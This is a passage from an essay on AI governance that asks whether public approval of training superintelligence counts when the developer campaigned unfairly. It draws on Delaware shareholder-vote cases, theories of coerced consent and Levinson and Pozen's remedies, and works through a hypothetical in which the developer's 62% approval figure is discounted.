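If a company campaigned unfairly for public approval of superintelligence, the equivalent of an order to bargain would be to declare that the public had banned it. It would be better to hold another vote, because people who approved it while badly informed haven't rejected it.

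A second vote helps only if nobody has built the system in the meantime. Fair conditions would also be much harder to restore after eight years of influence across a country than after a few weeks in one factory. And a government agency with the power to cancel national votes over unfair campaigning might use that power against votes the government had lost.

### Shareholders who approve a deal

Delaware, where many large American companies are legally based, gives an asker more protection once people have voted. In Corwin v. KKR Financial Holdings (2015), shareholders sued over their company's merger with the investment firm KKR. A KKR affiliate managed the company, and the shareholders argued that KKR controlled it, although KKR owned less than 1% of the shares. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, and held that if most of the disinterested shareholders approve a deal in a fully informed,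 uncoerced vote, courts should defer to the directors' business judgement. A challenger must then show that the directors wasted the company's assets, which is almost impossible. The rule doesn't cover a deal in which a controlling shareholder has a conflict of interest.

A shareholder who wants to avoid this rule can point to something important that the directors failed to disclose. The directors then have to show that the omission doesn't matter. In Morrison v. Berry (2018), the same court refused to protect the sale of a supermarket chain because shareholders had received only a partial account of the founder's dealings with the buyer.

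Coercion can be less obvious than a threat. In the 2017 Saba Software case, shareholders had to either accept a merger or keep shares they could hardly trade. Regulators had cancelled the shares' registration because the company had failed to correct its accounts. A lower Delaware court let the shareholders' lawsuit continue, partly because they might have voted for the merger just to escape this situation. A judge could similarly question approval of superintelligence if the people seeking that approval had helped remove the alternatives.

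Critics of Corwin point out that shareholders get only one vote. A shareholder may want the money from a merger and still think the directors were disloyal, but her vote for the merger protects them from her complaint. The public could likewise approve of superintelligence without approving of how the company campaigned for it.

Shareholders also have protections that citizens lack. A shareholder who dislikes a merger can usually sell her shares, and she can lose only what she invested. Nobody can opt out of the danger from superintelligence. Disinterested voters are also hard to identify. A patient who hopes for a cure and a driver who expects to lose his job both have a stake, and excluding everyone with a stake would leave hardly anyone to vote.

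### Who should prove what

The company should carry most of the burden of proof, because it claims to have permission and holds most of the records. But critics shouldn't be able to block its plan merely by demanding proof that nobody influenced anyone.

1. The company publishes its campaign spending, its message tests and its contracts with schools, clinics and institutes. If it withholds records, the judge may assume that they are unfavourable.
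2. A critic identifies a particular fault and shows that it may have changed the result. With approval at 62% and a threshold of 60%, the fault must plausibly account for more than 2 points.
3. The company then has to show that approval would have reached the threshold without the fault.

How sure the judge should be depends on what the approval is for. Civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not. Suppose the best estimate of approval without the fault is 61%, but the true figure could easily be between 55% and 67%. That might be good enough for a trial of medical software in ten hospitals, which the hospitals can stop. It is too uncertain for a step that nobody can undo, for the same reason that Lord Nicholls wanted a stronger explanation when a bargain was worse.

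This favours people who want nothing to change, but a judge who wrongly rejects an approval can usually ask the public again.

### Consent as a matter of degree

The judge also has to decide how much a defective approval should count. As the boxer case suggested, consent can make a wrong less serious without making the act permissible. In a footnote to *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future*, Dougherty (2020) says he argues elsewhere for adding this possibility to the usual division into valid and invalid consent.

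Dougherty argues that consent is invalid if someone gives it because she believes she would or might suffer an illegitimate penalty for refusing, even if the asker didn't cause her belief and doesn't know about it. For example, if a patient approves of the company's plan because she wrongly fears that it will punish her clinic if she refuses, her consent is invalid on his view, although the company never threatened anyone. He doesn't discuss people who consent because they expect that refusing will make no difference, so his argument doesn't settle how to count people who are resigned to superintelligence.

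If consent comes in degrees, a company that builds superintelligence with 62% approval, some of it defective, does less wrong than one that builds it with 35%. But weak consents don't add up to a strong one. If a hundred patients each give a surgeon seriously defective consent, he may not have permission to operate on any of them. Degrees of consent are more useful for deciding how severely to punish a company that has already gone ahead than for deciding whether to let one go ahead.

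### Dividing the company's 18 points

The judge compared districts with and without the company's campaign and found that the campaign had raised approval by 18 points, from 44% to 62%. Suppose investigators then give some people corrected information and find that 7 of those points came from accurate information, 8 from misleading claims and 3 from resignation.

The company gave people accurate information, including reports of what its systems had done in hospitals, but misled them by selecting its examples. One film showed a hospital where deaths had fallen after doctors began using the system, but left out four where nothing had changed. People became resigned to superintelligence because the company's experts treated it as inevitable in a series of interviews.

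The judge has no reason to remove the 7 points, because the company won them by telling people something true and relevant. If she removes the other 11, approval falls to 51%, below the 60% threshold.

She also has a deliberative poll of 600 people, 48% of whom approved. The margin of error is about 4 points, so approval among the whole public after similar deliberation would probably be between 44% and 52%.

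The 51% and the 48% measure different things, so their similarity could be a coincidence, although neither is near 60%. The 51% is an estimate of what people would think without two particular faults in the campaign. The 48% is an estimate of what they would think after a briefing and a discussion, which may have raised objections unrelated to the company's claims.

### Why subtraction is contestable

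The calculation implies that each point had a single cause, but causes can overlap. Suppose the accurate information alone would have raised approval by 7 points, the misleading claims alone by 12, and both together by 15. An investigator who tested the misleading claims separately would report 12 points. If the judge subtracted that and the 3 for resignation, she would get 47%, which is too low, because accurate information alone would have produced 51%. She should therefore ask how much approval a fair campaign would have produced instead of adding up the effects of unfair messages.

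The company could also say that if the judge's rules had stopped it from misleading people, it would have spent the money on more accurate films. That is plausible, and it might then have won more than 7 points. But it needed 16 to reach 60%. Since the company has to prove that a fair campaign would have succeeded, it can't just assert that extra films would have won the other 9.

People's reasons may also have changed. A woman who first approved because of the misleading hospital film may have read a lot since then and found better reasons. Her approval might survive a correction, and the investigators would be right to keep counting it. But someone who has spent years defending the plan to her friends might also ignore a correction out of pride.

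The most serious objection is that people approved, and the judge is replacing their answer with one they would have given under other conditions. Critics rightly complain when the company does this to a public that said no. The judge can answer that when she reduces 62% to 51%, she isn't counting the other 11% of the public as opponents. She only declines to let the company rely on their approval, and she can ask the same people again once they have better information.

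### Testing the opponents' campaign

If the judge examines only the company's faults, she will favour its opponents. Suppose the opponents also campaigned and lowered approval by 6 points, 2 through accurate warnings and 4 through misleading claims. One of their films, for example, implied that the company's software had killed patients who actually died of flu.

By the same rule, the judge keeps the effect of the accurate warnings and reverses the effect of the misleading claims, which raises approval from 51% to 55%. The result depends on what she discounts, as long as she discounts it on both sides.

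| What the judge discounts | Approval |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% |
| Resignation | 59% |
| Misleading claims | 58% |
| Misleading claims and resignation | 55% |

The plan passes only if she discounts nothing. A small error in the estimates could raise the 59% or the 58% to 60%, so she shouldn't treat either as a clear failure. If the opponents' misleading claims had lowered approval by 9 points instead of 4, even the last row would have reached 60%.

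The opponents also have to pass these tests before they can claim that the public supports a ban. Suppose 40% of participants in the deliberative poll rejected the plan and 12% didn't know. The opponents could truthfully say that the company lacks the approval it needs, but support for a ban would be 20 points short of the same threshold. They would also have to specify what the ban covers and how long it lasts, and show that they hadn't prevented the company from replying.

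Even so, the opponents get what they want for now, because the company can't start without a licence. They can defend that arrangement by citing the danger of an irreversible mistake, but they can't say that the public chose it.

### Two verdicts

The specification for the company's plan required 60% approval in two polls at least two years apart. The company has only one poll, so no judge who follows the specification can support a licence yet. Judges can still disagree about whether that first poll should count.

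A strict judge discounts approval that came from misleading claims or resignation, and puts approval at 55%. She thinks people who saw the hospital film didn't know what they were accepting a risk for, and that resigned people approved of this company rather than of superintelligence. The deliberative poll gives her another reason to doubt the 62%. She rules that the first poll doesn't count, and that the company must correct its claims and open its school contracts to other suppliers before an independent body polls the public again.

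A lenient judge counts all 62%. Like the NLRB, she expects adults to be sceptical of publicity. She can also cite Lord Nicholls, who thought it natural for a husband to exaggerate the prospects of his business, although he took inaccurate explanations of the transaction itself more seriously. In her view, someone who accepts superintelligence because it seems inevitable has made a reasonable judgement, and 600 people in a deliberative poll have no authority to overrule the country. She rules that the first poll counts, so the legislature may license the training if a second poll two years later also reaches 60%.

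The strict verdict is better here, mainly because nobody could reverse the decision and the company hasn't shown that a fair campaign would have won. The lenient approach would suit a new tram line, which a later council could close. The lenient judge also has no good explanation for why so few people approved after hearing both sides. She can fairly call the 48% advisory, but she would be relying on a public that seems likely to change its mind once better informed.

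The strict judge should still give some weight to the approval the company obtained. Around half the public seems to support the plan even after she corrects for the faults, and the company won some of that support honestly. This gives the legislature a reason to ask the public again under fairer conditions, but not to license the training.

### Four remedies

Levinson and Pozen find that lawmakers respond to failing consent in four ways, and each suggests a remedy here.

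Lawmakers most often define consent down, accepting a weaker version of it. For instance, courts enforce online contracts that hardly anyone reads. Levinson and Pozen see some sense in this, because flawed consent can still reflect people's interests and better consent may cost too much. The legislature could similarly lower the threshold to 50% or stop testing what people know. But a second national poll is cheap compared with building superintelligence, and if the legislature lowered the threshold after seeing 55% approval, it would be choosing the result.

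A second response is to abandon consent and rely on rules about what people may do. Levinson and Pozen think the case for consent is weakest where people value it mainly as a means to something else and it repeatedly fails to achieve it. For example, few people want a vote on which preservatives are safe, as long as a competent regulator keeps their food safe. The legislature could license or ban superintelligence on the safety evidence alone, without claiming that the public had consented. This would be honest, and it may be the best way to decide whether the controls work. It is less suitable for deciding whether people want to live with machines that greatly outperform them, since many would want a say in that whatever the experts concluded.

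The legislature could instead strengthen the rules that protect consent. European data protection law requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and lets people withdraw it. For the company's plan, stronger rules could require published corrections and a separate question about a ban. People couldn't withdraw consent once the system was irreversible, but the legislature could require new approval before each larger training run.

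Levinson and Pozen doubt that such rules achieve much alone. Disclosure often gives people too little information, too much, or the wrong kind, and it leaves the stronger party as strong as before. They think it is best to change the conditions that make good consent difficult. The legislature could reduce the company's power by banning exclusive contracts in schools, or increase the public's power by paying for an independent assistant and for associations that can negotiate with developers.

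They warn that these changes can restrict some people's choices, and call this a consent–consent trade-off. A union, for example, helps workers bargain together but may charge fees to workers who would rather not pay. A school that likes the company's assistant might have to give up the discount it gets for using no other assistant. That loss seems acceptable if pupils can then get a second opinion about superintelligence, but the legislature should compensate the school.

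The legislature should open the contracts first and start the two-year wait only when schools and clinics have the second assistant. If it opens them a month before the second poll, most people will still answer based on what they heard over the previous eight years. The legislature should also get both campaigns to agree on the questions and the threshold before the wait starts. Levinson and Pozen note that democracies depend on losers accepting defeat. That is harder when there may be no second chance, so both sides must accept the rules before they know the result.
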